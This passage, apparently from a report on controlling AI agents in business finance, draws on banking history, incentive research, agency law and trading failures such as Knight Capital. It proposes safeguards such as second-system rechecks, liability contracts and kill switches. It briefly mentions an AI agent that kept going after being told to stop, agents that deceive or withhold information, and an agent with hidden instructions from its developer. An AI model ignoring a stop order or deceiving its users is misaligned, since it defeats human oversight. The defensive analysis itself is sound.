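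Compulsory leave may not expose a fraud that continues without the employee's involvement. A clerk who has added a false supplier to the approved list can go on holiday while the firm continues to pay that supplier's invoices. The Federal Reserve does not rely on compulsory leave alone, and warns that no single control can prevent fraud.

### What rotation can do for an AI agent

The Argentine officers spoke up because they were concerned for their careers. Bankers take more risks when they have less to fear from losing their jobs. Kecht and Schneider (2026) found in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk* that when bankers' prospects of a job elsewhere improved by one standard deviation, their banks' lending to riskier companies grew 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points faster.

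An AI agent has no career, so a firm that tells its invoice agent it will be replaced in June has no good reason to expect more candid reports in May. The Argentine bank got better ratings even from officers it never moved, but a firm with an AI agent benefits only from what the replacement finds. But the agent also has no motive to neglect an invoice and leave it for its replacement, so the firm will probably also avoid the problem the Indian bank had.

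The remaining benefit of rotation is a second opinion. Hertzberg and colleagues quote Holmstrom's 1982 suggestion that rotation provides "independent readings" of the circumstances in which people work. A reading's independence depends on what the firm replaces.

| Replacement | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the old agent's notes | A false fact or planted instruction that the agent saved in its notes | Anything the model itself misreads |
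| A different model, without the notes | Many of the first model's own mistakes | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person with the original documents | Mistakes common to AI models, and gaps in the agent's instructions | Slips due to haste or boredom |

An agent that works for months may keep notes, such as "this supplier never sends delivery notes" or "new bank details confirmed by phone". They are useful if true, but a false one can misdirect payments for as long as the agent relies on it. A fresh copy without the notes would expose that error but repeat any misreading that comes from the model itself. Handing the work to a different model is better, although models from different companies also share many errors.

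A person would take the freshest look at the agent's work, but cannot replace the agent for long. The invoice agent handles about 5,000 invoices in two weeks. At ten minutes each, that is 833 hours of work for a person, so the firm would need more than ten full-time clerks for those two weeks, at a cost of $30,000.

Rotation and leave still work on the people who run AI agents, but the agents create a loophole in the two-week rule because software can keep up an embezzler's deception while he or she is away. Before going on leave, an accounts clerk who has diverted a supplier's payment could instruct an agent to answer the supplier's emails with apologies and a promise to pay next week. When an employee goes on compulsory leave, the firm should therefore also suspend any agents, scheduled tasks and saved instructions that the employee controls. A colleague should do the work with a separate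 login and write new instructions for any agent used.

### Redoing the open cases

The manufacturer can keep its invoice agent in place and check its work by periodically having a second system reprocess the invoices that the agent has processed but the firm has not yet paid. The second system should run on a different developer's model. It should receive the original invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and bank details on file, but not the agent's notes or decisions, and it should have no power to make payments. A person then settles each disagreement by checking the documents.

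Suppose the firm does this each quarter with one week's invoices, about 2,500 of them. Running the second system costs ten cents an invoice, or $250. An employee spends two days setting it up and testing it, which costs $576 at $36 an hour. The agent has made the wrong decision on about 12 of the invoices, and the second system disagrees with 80% of those decisions and 2% of the correct ones. That makes about 60 disagreements, which cost $360 to settle at $6 each. The total is just under $1,200 a quarter.

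For the same money, a person could inspect 200 payments chosen at random. Suppose the agent has started to mishandle one invoice in 1,000, perhaps those in a particular foreign currency, and people recognize 80% of the faults they see. Inspecting 200 payments would have about a 15% chance of finding the problem. Having a second system redo 2,500 invoices would have about an 80% chance, as long as that system doesn't make the same mistake. If it does, only the inspector can find the fault, so the firm should keep its monthly inspections.

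The cost depends heavily on false alarms. If the second system disagreed with 10% of the correct decisions, the firm would have about 260 disagreements to settle and the exercise would cost nearly $2,400. At the Argentine bank, new officers rarely lowered a borrower's rating, apparently because they had to justify a downgrade with evidence. The manufacturer can similarly require the second system to cite the document and figure behind each objection.

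The second system can only check decisions against the records the firm has kept. If the first agent paid an invoice because a supplier explained a price increase over the phone, and nobody saved a record of the call, the second system will flag a good payment. The firm would learn as little from that flag as the Indian bank did from a bad loan. For credit decisions that depend on visits and conversations, it may be better to have a person contact a few borrowers again than to have another model reread sparse files.

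If the exercise is only quarterly, a new fault could go unnoticed for almost three months, so the firm should also redo a batch whenever the vendor updates the agent's model. It can redo the longest-running cases every time, such as disputed invoices, credits that suppliers owe, and exceptions that the agent applies from its notes. A mistaken exception can stay in the notes for years, while an ordinary invoice is open for only a few days.

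## Bonds, pay and liability

Besides limiting and inspecting an agent's work, a bank can arrange for the agent to lose money when the work goes badly. Banks have asked agents for bonds, tied their pay to results, and paid them well enough to make them fear dismissal. An AI agent has no money to lose, so a firm that wants this kind of protection has to get it from the companies that build, sell or insure the agent.

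### Sureties for Scottish bankers

According to Electric Scotland, the merchants and lawyers who ran Scottish bank branches as agents around 1800 each signed a bond of fidelity together with guarantors, who would have to pay if the agent abused the bank's trust. The bank paid each agent a commission on the business he did, and he had to pay his clerks and cover any bad debts out of it. If an agent earned 1% on the bills he bought for the bank, he would make £200 on £20,000 of bills, and a single bad bill for £200 would wipe that out. At the Medici branch in Bruges, by contrast, Portinari bore only 27.5% of each loss.

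The commission was often modest, but men wanted the post because it gave them influence in the town and brought customers to their own businesses. They stood to lose both benefits if the bank dismissed them. But once towns the size of Perth and Stirling had five or six banks each, the banks could not find enough capable businessmen willing to bear the risk, and they gradually appointed salaried managers from their own staff instead.

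Clerks needed guarantors too. *Letter from Robert Scott Moncrieff*, a set of letters from November 1801 that NatWest Group published in 2022, describes the arrival of a new teller named Scott at the Royal Bank of Scotland's Glasgow office. Scott Moncrieff, one of the bank's two agents there, asked head office to draw up a £1,000 bond and send it directly to Scott's father. Within days Scott was £5 short, and two other tellers were short by a few pounds each. Scott Moncrieff blamed the crowds and hoped the money would turn up. The bond was 200 times Scott's shortage, so the bank presumably wanted it to cover more serious losses than miscounts.

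A father made a good guarantor for a teller because he had money, some influence over his son, and knowledge of him that the bank lacked. If the father had refused to sign, the bank would have had reason to doubt the son before giving him a till.

The same letters describe a negotiation over a liability cap. The Royal Bank and a rival wanted the owners of a stagecoach to carry their boxes of money, but the owners were nervous about guaranteeing the full contents. Under the proposed terms, each bank would pay £50 and the owners would cover any loss up to £1,000 per bank, 20 times the payment.

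No bond or agreement covered everything. The University of Glasgow's *Craig as a provincial banker* reproduces the letters of George Craig, the Leith Banking Company's agent in Galashiels. In 1822, head office returned a forged £1 note to him and made him bear the loss. Craig replied that the bank should bear at least half of it, because their agreement did not deal with forgeries.

### Pay that makes dismissal hurt

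An employer can give an employee something to lose without asking for a bond. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that governments deter police and inspectors from taking bribes by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them money. By the same arithmetic as for inspections, an employee who could gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught must stand to lose more than $40,000. If the chance is only 5%, dismissal has to cost more than $190,000, so an employer that rarely checks has to pay very well.

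Suppose a bank pays a clerk $4,000 a year above the going rate. With ten years left to work, the clerk has $40,000 to lose (ignoring interest). In the last year, the clerk has only $4,000 to lose, which is too little to deter a $10,000 theft. Becker and Stigler therefore added a pension that the employee forfeits on dismissal. To keep the scheme from costing the employer more than ordinary wages, they suggested an entrance fee. The clerk might pay $40,000 on joining, receive $2,000 a year in interest on top of normal pay, and get the $40,000 back on retirement, so an honest clerk would lose nothing.

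But few clerks could raise such a sum, and a dishonest employer could keep it by inventing a reason to dismiss them. The Scottish bond avoided the first problem because a guarantor paid only if something went wrong.

### Paying for what the firm can count

Pay can also reward good work directly, but a firm can only reward what it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model shows how much this matters. Suppose a bank can count the accounts a clerk sells but cannot tell how well the clerk advises customers. If the clerk is indifferent to risk, the best reward for each extra hour of selling is

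B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ is the value to the bank of an hour's selling, B₂ is the value of an hour's advice, and k is the amount of advice the clerk gives up for each extra hour of selling. If selling is worth $100 an hour, advice is worth $150, and each extra hour of selling displaces half an hour of advice, the bank should pay only $25. If it displaces 48 minutes, the formula gives minus $20, so the bank should pay a fixed salary and no commission at all. A clerk who dislikes risk should get less commission still. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that on a fixed salary they will divide their time as the employer asks.

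Wells Fargo judged its branch staff largely by the number of products they sold. In September 2016, three public authorities, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, fined the bank a total of $185 million because employees had opened accounts without customers' consent. The bureau's order cited the bank's analysis, which found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Employees had moved customers' money into new accounts without permission and made up email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The suspect accounts brought in only about $2.4 million in fees. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people over five years. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations and admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed staff to meet unrealistic sales goals.

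Staff not only neglected customers in order to sell, as the model predicts, but also faked sales. A 2017 report by the bank's independent directors found that employees who had misbehaved blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses, although the bonuses also gave too much weight to sales. Becker and Stigler's remedy can therefore backfire, because fear of dismissal gives employees a reason to cheat if they are more likely to lose their jobs for missing a target than for inventing an account.

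In 2005, a large American bank tested the effect of commission by moving about half of the loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume they lent. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, analysed more than 30,000 small business loan applications that over 130 officers handled in 2004 and 2005. The table shows how the work of the officers on commission changed relative to that of the officers who stayed on salary.

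| Measure | Change under commission |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of approving a loan | Up 31% |
| Size of approved loans | Up 15% |
| Time taken to decide | Down by half |
| Officers' own risk ratings of approved borrowers | Better by 30% of a standard deviation |
| Default within 12 months | Up 28%, from about 4.3% to 5.5% |

The officers on commission rated their borrowers as safer, but more of those borrowers defaulted. Their ratings counted for twice as much in the approval decision as before, yet contained no extra information about who would default. They approved more loans in the second half of the month, when another loan added more to their bonus, and loans from the end of the month defaulted more often. About two-thirds of the increase in defaults came from loans that officers on salary would not have made, or from loans that were too large.

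The bank split officers into the two groups by which of two old personnel systems held their records, rather than at random, but the groups' applicants and decisions had looked alike in 2004. The bank got some of what it wanted, since fewer customers withdrew after receiving an offer and the average loan still made money. The riskiest loans did not make money, because officers charged those borrowers about the same interest as safe ones.

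Commission can work better when it depends on repayment. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had 209 loan officers from Indian banks judge past loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers who earned a bonus for every loan they approved approved more loans and rated the same loans as less risky. Strong rewards for repaid loans, combined with penalties for defaults, led officers to examine the files more carefully and lend more profitably. These benefits shrank when officers had to wait for their pay or could not lose any of their own money, so the experiment supports the old practice of making a Scottish agent cover his bad debts.

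### The firm's liability in law

An AI agent cannot sign a bond, and it does not work harder for a bonus or fear losing a pension. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that it cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke, holds that an AI system "lacks capacity" to be an agent under American common law, according to Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

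DeMott was the chief drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A person can be an individual, an organisation, a government body or any other entity that can hold rights and owe duties, and software is none of these. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* reaches the same conclusion for the United Kingdom. It describes AI models as property, so a business that uses one has a contract with the supplier but no relationship of trust with the software. The software owes the business no duty of loyalty, and the business gets from the supplier what their contract provides.

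A firm remains responsible for what its AI agent does, even though the agent has no legal standing. Air Canada's chatbot once described a refund policy that the airline did not have. In its defence, Air Canada claimed that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. Better Markets expects courts to hold firms to something close to strict liability for their AI agents' actions, which would not require proof of fault.

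Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) describes three ways a human agent can bind a principal. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent emails a steel supplier and promises to pay 5% above the agreed price. If the firm's instructions let the agent negotiate prices, it has actual authority. If they do not, but the firm has let the agent settle prices with the supplier before, the supplier may reasonably believe the agent has authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. If the finance director learns of the promise and accepts the steel anyway, the firm has ratified it. A court that follows DeMott would not need these doctrines, since it could treat the email as the firm's own, much as if an employee had sent it by fax.

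DeMott made that sort of comparison in 2006, likening software agents to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Kolt considers such comparisons outdated, because AI agents can now deceive people and withhold information. But Kolt does not propose applying agency law to AI directly. A principal is generally less liable for an agent it controls less, so Kolt warns that a naive application would give firms an incentive to avoid controlling their AI agents. Kolt would instead place liability on those best able to prevent the harm and to pay for it, including firms that choose or supervise an agent carelessly.

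Kolt also doubts whether two familiar legal rules suit AI agents. The law usually limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, but much of what these agents do is hard to foresee. The law also holds specialists to a higher standard of care. A developer might therefore avoid building a specialised accounting agent and leave that work to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

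Other scholars disagree about whether AI agents are more like tools or people. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, questions Kolt's treatment of them as actors. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers also act as hidden principals, and that agency law can't yet deal with them but could adapt. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has given it instructions, hidden from the user, to favour retailers that share their revenue. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that several companies, including the model's developer, the vendor and the tool suppliers, share control over an AI agent, so none of them fits the legal role of agent.

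Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic. They argue that ordinary software engineering addresses several of these concerns, perhaps more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. They point in particular to the separation between a program that makes requests and the server that decides whether to grant them. For example, a payment system that refuses anything above $1,500 works whether or not the agent fears a penalty. But such a limit does not help a supplier who has already relied on a false promise.

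Some writers have suggested making AI systems legal persons with assets of their own. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, regards legal personhood as a precondition for letting an AI manage a company. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can get the same practical result without personhood by attributing an AI system's acts to people and companies. Giving an AI agent $50,000 of its own would help compensate its victims. But someone else would have to provide the money, and having it would not make the agent more careful, so the arrangement would amount to a $50,000 bond from whoever paid.

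### What banks tell customers who use AI agents

The firm may also have to bear losses that its bank would otherwise share. National Law Review summarises the terms that four large American financial companies set for customers' AI agents in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | No outside AI agent may log in as a customer. From January 2027, a customer who gives one access authorises everything it does |
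| Charles Schwab | October 16 | Blocks outside agents that try to move money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week |
| Citigroup | October 16 | No outside agent may log in or make transactions |
| Wells Fargo | November 24 | Customers may use agents at their own risk. The bank treats every transaction by an agent as authorised, accepts no duty to monitor it, and may end its access at any time |

JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share account data through approved services that cannot move money, and Schwab is developing similar connections. The banks have a good security argument. A bank can't tell an AI agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer, so it can't give the agent a lower limit or keep a separate record of what the agent does. The banks also have a commercial motive, because AI agents could move household savings to accounts that pay more interest.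 This could cost banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate.

These terms matter to the manufacturer too, because National Law Review suggests that banks consider adding similar ones to their agreements with business customers. Suppose the invoice agent logs in to the firm's online banking with an employee's password and pays an impostor $40,000. Under terms like Wells Fargo's, the bank could treat the payment as authorised, even if the firm had told the agent never to pay more than $1,500. It would be safer to use a connection that the bank provides for AI agents, with separate permissions and limits for each agent. The bank could then refuse the payment, and its records would show that the agent had requested it.

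A third party dealing with an agent needs to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have neglected this need.

### Who could share the loss

The firm that uses the AI agent bears the loss from a wrong payment unless another party has agreed to share it. Kolt's two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the means to pay for it, help identify parties that could share the loss.

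| Party | What it can do to prevent losses | What it can put at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Train and test the model | Its capital, and its reputation with every customer |
| Vendor of the agent | Choose the model, write the standing instructions, test updates | Its fees, a bond or a promise to cover losses |
| Firm using the agent | Set limits, review payments, inspect the work | The money it pays out |
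| Insurer | Set conditions and charge careless firms more | Its capital |

The developer is a little like the teller's father, since it shaped the model's behaviour and usually has money. But it knows nothing about the manufacturer's suppliers and may have no contract with the manufacturer. The vendor is closer to the work and easier to hold to a promise, though it may be a small company. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* notes that a business's chance of recovering money from an AI supplier depends largely on the wording of the contract.

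An insurer can pay for a loss that would ruin the firm or the vendor, but insurance can also make the firm careless. The manufacturer spends $72,000 a year reviewing its large invoices, which reduces its yearly losses from $1.2 million to $456,000. If an insurer covered all wrong payments for a fixed premium, the firm could save $72,000 a year by stopping the reviews, and the insurer would pay out $744,000 more. The insurer would have to require the reviews, inspect them, or leave the firm to bear much of each loss. Insuring against losses that occur every month makes little sense, because the premium has to cover them as well as the insurer's costs. A firm gets more from insurance against rare, large losses.

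AI agents are likely to cause such losses at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms like the manufacturer, and each has a 10% chance each year that its agent misreads the account number on all 200 invoices with an unusual layout. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors on large invoices, each affected firm loses $152,000. If the faults are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $1.5 million. If all 100 agents run on the same model and one faulty update affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $15.2 million in the tenth. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. A bank that took bonds from the fathers of 100 tellers faced simultaneous losses like these only if the tellers conspired.

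### What a vendor can hide

Making the vendor responsible for results creates a new principal-agent problem, because the firm can't see how the vendor produces them. The vendor might quietly run the agent on a cheaper model, or let the model do less computation on each invoice. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analysed both choices together in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. They point out that vendors usually charge by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), which makes the problem worse because it rewards them for using more tokens than a job needs and for secretly switching to a cheaper model.

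In their model, the customer sees only the quality of the output, q, and pays the vendor a share α of its value. Quality rises with the number of tokens x, but more and more slowly:

q = M·(1 − e^(−k·x))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. The vendor chooses the model and the number of tokens that maximise α·q − c·x, where c is the cost of a token. For any one model, it uses

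x = (1/k)·ln(α/τ), with τ = c/(M·k)

and if its share is below τ, it uses none. As the share rises, the vendor at first spends more tokens on the cheap model. The main result is that, at a certain threshold share, it switches to the better model and quality jumps. In some cases, the better model is the more profitable choice at every share, and in others no share is high enough to make the vendor switch.

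Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small models answering mathematics questions. For one pair, two sizes of Llama 3.2 with top accuracies of 50% and 82%, they assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. The threshold share for the vendor was 36.7%. Raising the vendor's share from 14% to just below the threshold increases accuracy only from 43% to 47%, but at the threshold accuracy jumps to about 70%. The customer does best by paying exactly the threshold share, although it then keeps less than two-thirds of the value. Together, the customer and vendor still end up about 5% worse off than if the customer ran the larger model itself, a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

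For two DeepSeek models, the threshold was about 73%. Simulated vendors that learned by trial and error switched at shares fairly close to the predictions, for example 41% for the Llama pair. However, the researchers chose the prices, and the customer in the model can check quality at no cost, which the manufacturer can't do because it may not discover a wrong payment until a supplier complains.

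Even so, the result is a warning to firms negotiating with vendors that a slightly higher fee may bring no noticeable improvement if it leaves the vendor below the threshold. The firm could name the model in the contract, but it would have to take the vendor's word for which model was running. It can check the vendor's results itself by planting test invoices, as it does with its human reviewers.

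### One contract

Suppose the manufacturer pays its vendor 50 cents an invoice, or $60,000 a year. The manufacturer reviews its large invoices but still loses $38,000 a month, or $456,000 a year, to wrong payments. If the vendor has agreed to cover wrong payments up to one year's fees, it pays $60,000, or 13% of the loss, and the manufacturer bears the other $396,000.

The cap also removes most of the vendor's reason to be careful. In an average year, losses reach $60,000 by the middle of February, and after that the vendor pays nothing for further mistakes. Suppose it could save five cents an invoice, or $6,000 a year, by switching to a cheaper model that raises the error rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. The extra errors would cost the manufacturer another $91,200 a year. The next table shows whether the vendor would gain from the switch.

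| What the vendor covers | Its payments now | Its payments with the cheaper model | Its overall gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| All losses up to $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| 13% of all losses, with no cap | $59,000 | $71,000 | −$6,000 |

The second and third contracts cost the vendor about the same in an average year, but only the third gives it a reason to keep the better model. A cap on liability makes the vendor pay for routine losses but leaves the firm to pay for very large ones.

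Neither contract is realistic at the present fee, because the vendor would pay out almost everything it earned. The vendor would have to charge roughly twice as much, and the firm's compensation would then come out of the higher fees it had paid. The firm gains only to the extent that the contract makes the vendor more careful.

The firm may do better to bear ordinary losses itself and have the vendor cover losses above $600,000 a year. Chance alone would push losses that high in only about one year in 100. But if a faulty update raised the error rate to 2% for three months, losses for the year would reach $798,000 and the vendor would owe $198,000. The vendor would therefore have good reason to test its updates, but not to avoid the slightly worse model, so the firm would still need to monitor the error rate. The contract should also require the firm to keep reviewing large invoices, or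 the vendor could have to pay for the firm's neglect.

Such a promise needs a cap well above a year's fees. If the vendor accepted the coach owners' proposed ratio of 20 times the payment, it would be liable for up to $1.2 million. A small vendor could sign that and go bankrupt at the first large claim. The manufacturer can therefore ask for a guarantee from the vendor's bank or insurer, just as the Royal Bank did not rely on a young teller's own promise to pay.

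## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority

A guarantee from the vendor's bank compensates the firm after a loss, but the loss keeps growing until someone stops the agent. If a fault sends r wrong payments a minute, each for an amount a, and lasts for T minutes, the firm loses

r × a × T

Limits on single payments hold down a. T depends on how long people take to notice the fault, decide what to do and cut the agent off, so the firm has to control T separately. A branch manager might make only a few bad loans a month, so a bank that took a week to withdraw his authority would usually lose little by the delay.

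Suppose the invoice agent is clearing a two-day backlog of small invoices when a faulty update makes it misread every account number. Every minute, it sends 20 payments of $500, each to a different wrong account, so the limit per payee doesn't catch them. The firm loses $10,000 a minute, or $450,000 in 45 minutes, which is about how long the American broker Knight Capital took to stop its own faulty program in 2012.

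### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without anyone approving each one. SMARS followed fixed rules, unlike an AI agent, but it is the closest precedent in finance for software acting with a firm's full authority. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

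The program still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

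From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then processed 212 customer orders with the old code. Because the counting no longer worked, the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

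In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

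Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted positions grew by $2 million in about a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

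The technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too and made the problem worse. Nobody had told them when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost roughly $50 million if they had disconnected SMARS after five minutes.

The SEC points out that a second check of the servers could have prevented the episode, but stopping a system quickly also limits losses from mistakes nobody has foreseen. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether it could block bad orders whatever system they came from.

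### A slower mistake at Citigroup

How quickly a fault does damage matters as much as how long it lasts. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27.8 million and describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that a trader could override. Firmer controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spread its sales over the rest of the day. Other controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion. When the trader cancelled everything after 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth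 of Knight's loss, although the mistaken order was far larger than Knight's positions.

Eight minutes before the trader placed the order, the desk monitoring the algorithm had taken over from colleagues on leave. It received 284 alerts about the order and escalated none of them. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup was lucky that the trader noticed the mistake, and a firm can't count on an AI agent to notice its own.

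### Rules for trading software

Knight paid a $12 million penalty under the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, which was adopted in 2010. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The European Union has more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. The table compares the SEC's rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), with the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

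| | US market access rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order goes out | Reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders of the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates | Block orders above limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages |
| If software keeps repeating itself | No separate requirement | Disable it after a set number of runs, until a designated person switches it back on |
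| While trading continues | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Raise alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
| Testing | Review the controls at least once a year; the chief executive certifies that they comply | Test systems yearly at twice the busiest volume of the past six months, and test the shutdown arrangements yearly |

The US rule requires a broker to keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to a customer whose orders it carries. The rule does not mention a switch that cancels orders already sent, but the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule partly by failing to tell staff when to disconnect a system.

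The EU calls its emergency stop a kill functionality. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, a firm must be able to withdraw all or some of its orders immediately with one decision, though not necessarily with a single button. To withdraw only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one.

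Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when the member's own systems cannot do so and it asks the exchange to cancel them.

A yearly review of controls can miss important risks. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Brokers base these certificates on periodic tests, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on those tests. The EU's test at double volume is more demanding, and might have shown that Knight's monitoring tool was slow.

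The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate checks before trading at all ten firms it examined. Many of these checks blocked bad orders at the firm's own gateway, before they reached an exchange. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls. The review does not measure whether the rules have reduced losses.

### Withdrawing an AI agent's authority

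According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), American brokers may need new kinds of oversight for AI agents, such as tracking what the agents do and restricting their access to systems. Much of what a firm needs to stop an agent quickly has to be in place before the agent starts work.

The agent needs its own login for each system it uses, so that the firm can lock it out without also locking out an accounts clerk whose login it would otherwise share. Separate logins also allow separate limits and records.

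An agent's authority should also expire unless someone renews it. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the code could still send orders in 2012 because nobody had removed it. Tomašev and colleagues propose standing permissions for routine, reversible work and, for anything riskier, permissions that last only as long as the task. The manufacturer could have the invoice agent's payment rights expire every evening and have an employee renew them each morning. If a fault starts after everyone has gone home, the agent then loses its access even if nobody notices the fault. The agent must not be able to renew the rights itself, and the employee should check the previous day's totals before renewing them.

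A firm has to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. Telling it to stop is worth trying, but it may carry on, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the web form. The payment system should therefore refuse everything from the agent's login. It must check the login at every payment, because otherwise an agent that has already signed in could keep paying. The firm can also arrange for its bank to block the agent's payments on request, much as an exchange can cancel a member's orders.

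A firm should be able to stop an agent without waiting for the vendor, even if the agent runs on the vendor's computers. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises trading firms to make sure they can suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

Any accounts employee should be able to stop the agent, but only a named person should be able to restart it. Stopping it by mistake does little harm, while restarting it too soon could let the fault continue. Staff also need to know to stop the agent before looking for the cause, whereas Knight's technicians looked for the cause first.

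After stopping an agent, the firm has to deal with its unfinished work. An emergency stop in trading cancels only orders that have not yet turned into trades, so it could not have undone the trades Knight had already made. Invoices are less urgent than share orders, so the manufacturer can hold every payment in a queue for an hour before sending it to the bank. If it notices the fault after 45 minutes, it can cancel all 900 wrong payments and lose nothing. The queue has to be outside the agent's control, or a faulty agent could release the payments early.

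The agent may also have stopped between sending a payment and recording it. If it restarts from its own records, it will pay the same invoice twice. The payment system can prevent this by giving each invoice a reference and refusing a second payment with the same one. Reverting to an earlier version of the software is not a safe substitute for stopping the agent, because the earlier version may also contain faults, as Knight's did.

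The invoice agent may have started other agents to help it, for example to read invoices in batches. If it gave them copies of its login, or they have their own, they may carry on after the firm stops the first agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions a helper needs, and that suspicious behaviour should cancel permissions all the way down the chain of agents, but they have not tested this. For invoices, the simplest safeguard is to give the helpers no payment rights.

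Finally, people have to be able to take over the agent's work. Replacing it completely would take more than ten clerks, and the firm can't keep that many on standby, but it can still process the large invoices by hand. There are only about 50 a day, so one employee can prepare them while the usual reviewer checks them. They account for more than three-quarters of the money the firm pays out, and most small invoices can wait a few days.

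Another AI agent could handle the remaining work if it does not have the same fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in advance. They also warn that automatic replacement can pass a task back and forth between agents that are barely able to do it, so they recommend a waiting period between switches.

### An hourly cap

People may take too long to act, so the payment system should also be able to stop the agent automatically. Suppose the manufacturer caps unreviewed payments at $25,000 an hour, in addition to its daily limit of $300,000. If the agent spreads its work over a 12-hour day, it pays an average of $18,750 an hour in small invoices, so the hourly cap is a third higher than its average. The table shows how much the firm loses when the faulty agent sends $10,000 a minute and only one of these stops is in place.

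| What stops the agent | Time until the stop | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cap of $25,000 | 2½ minutes | 50 | $25,000 |
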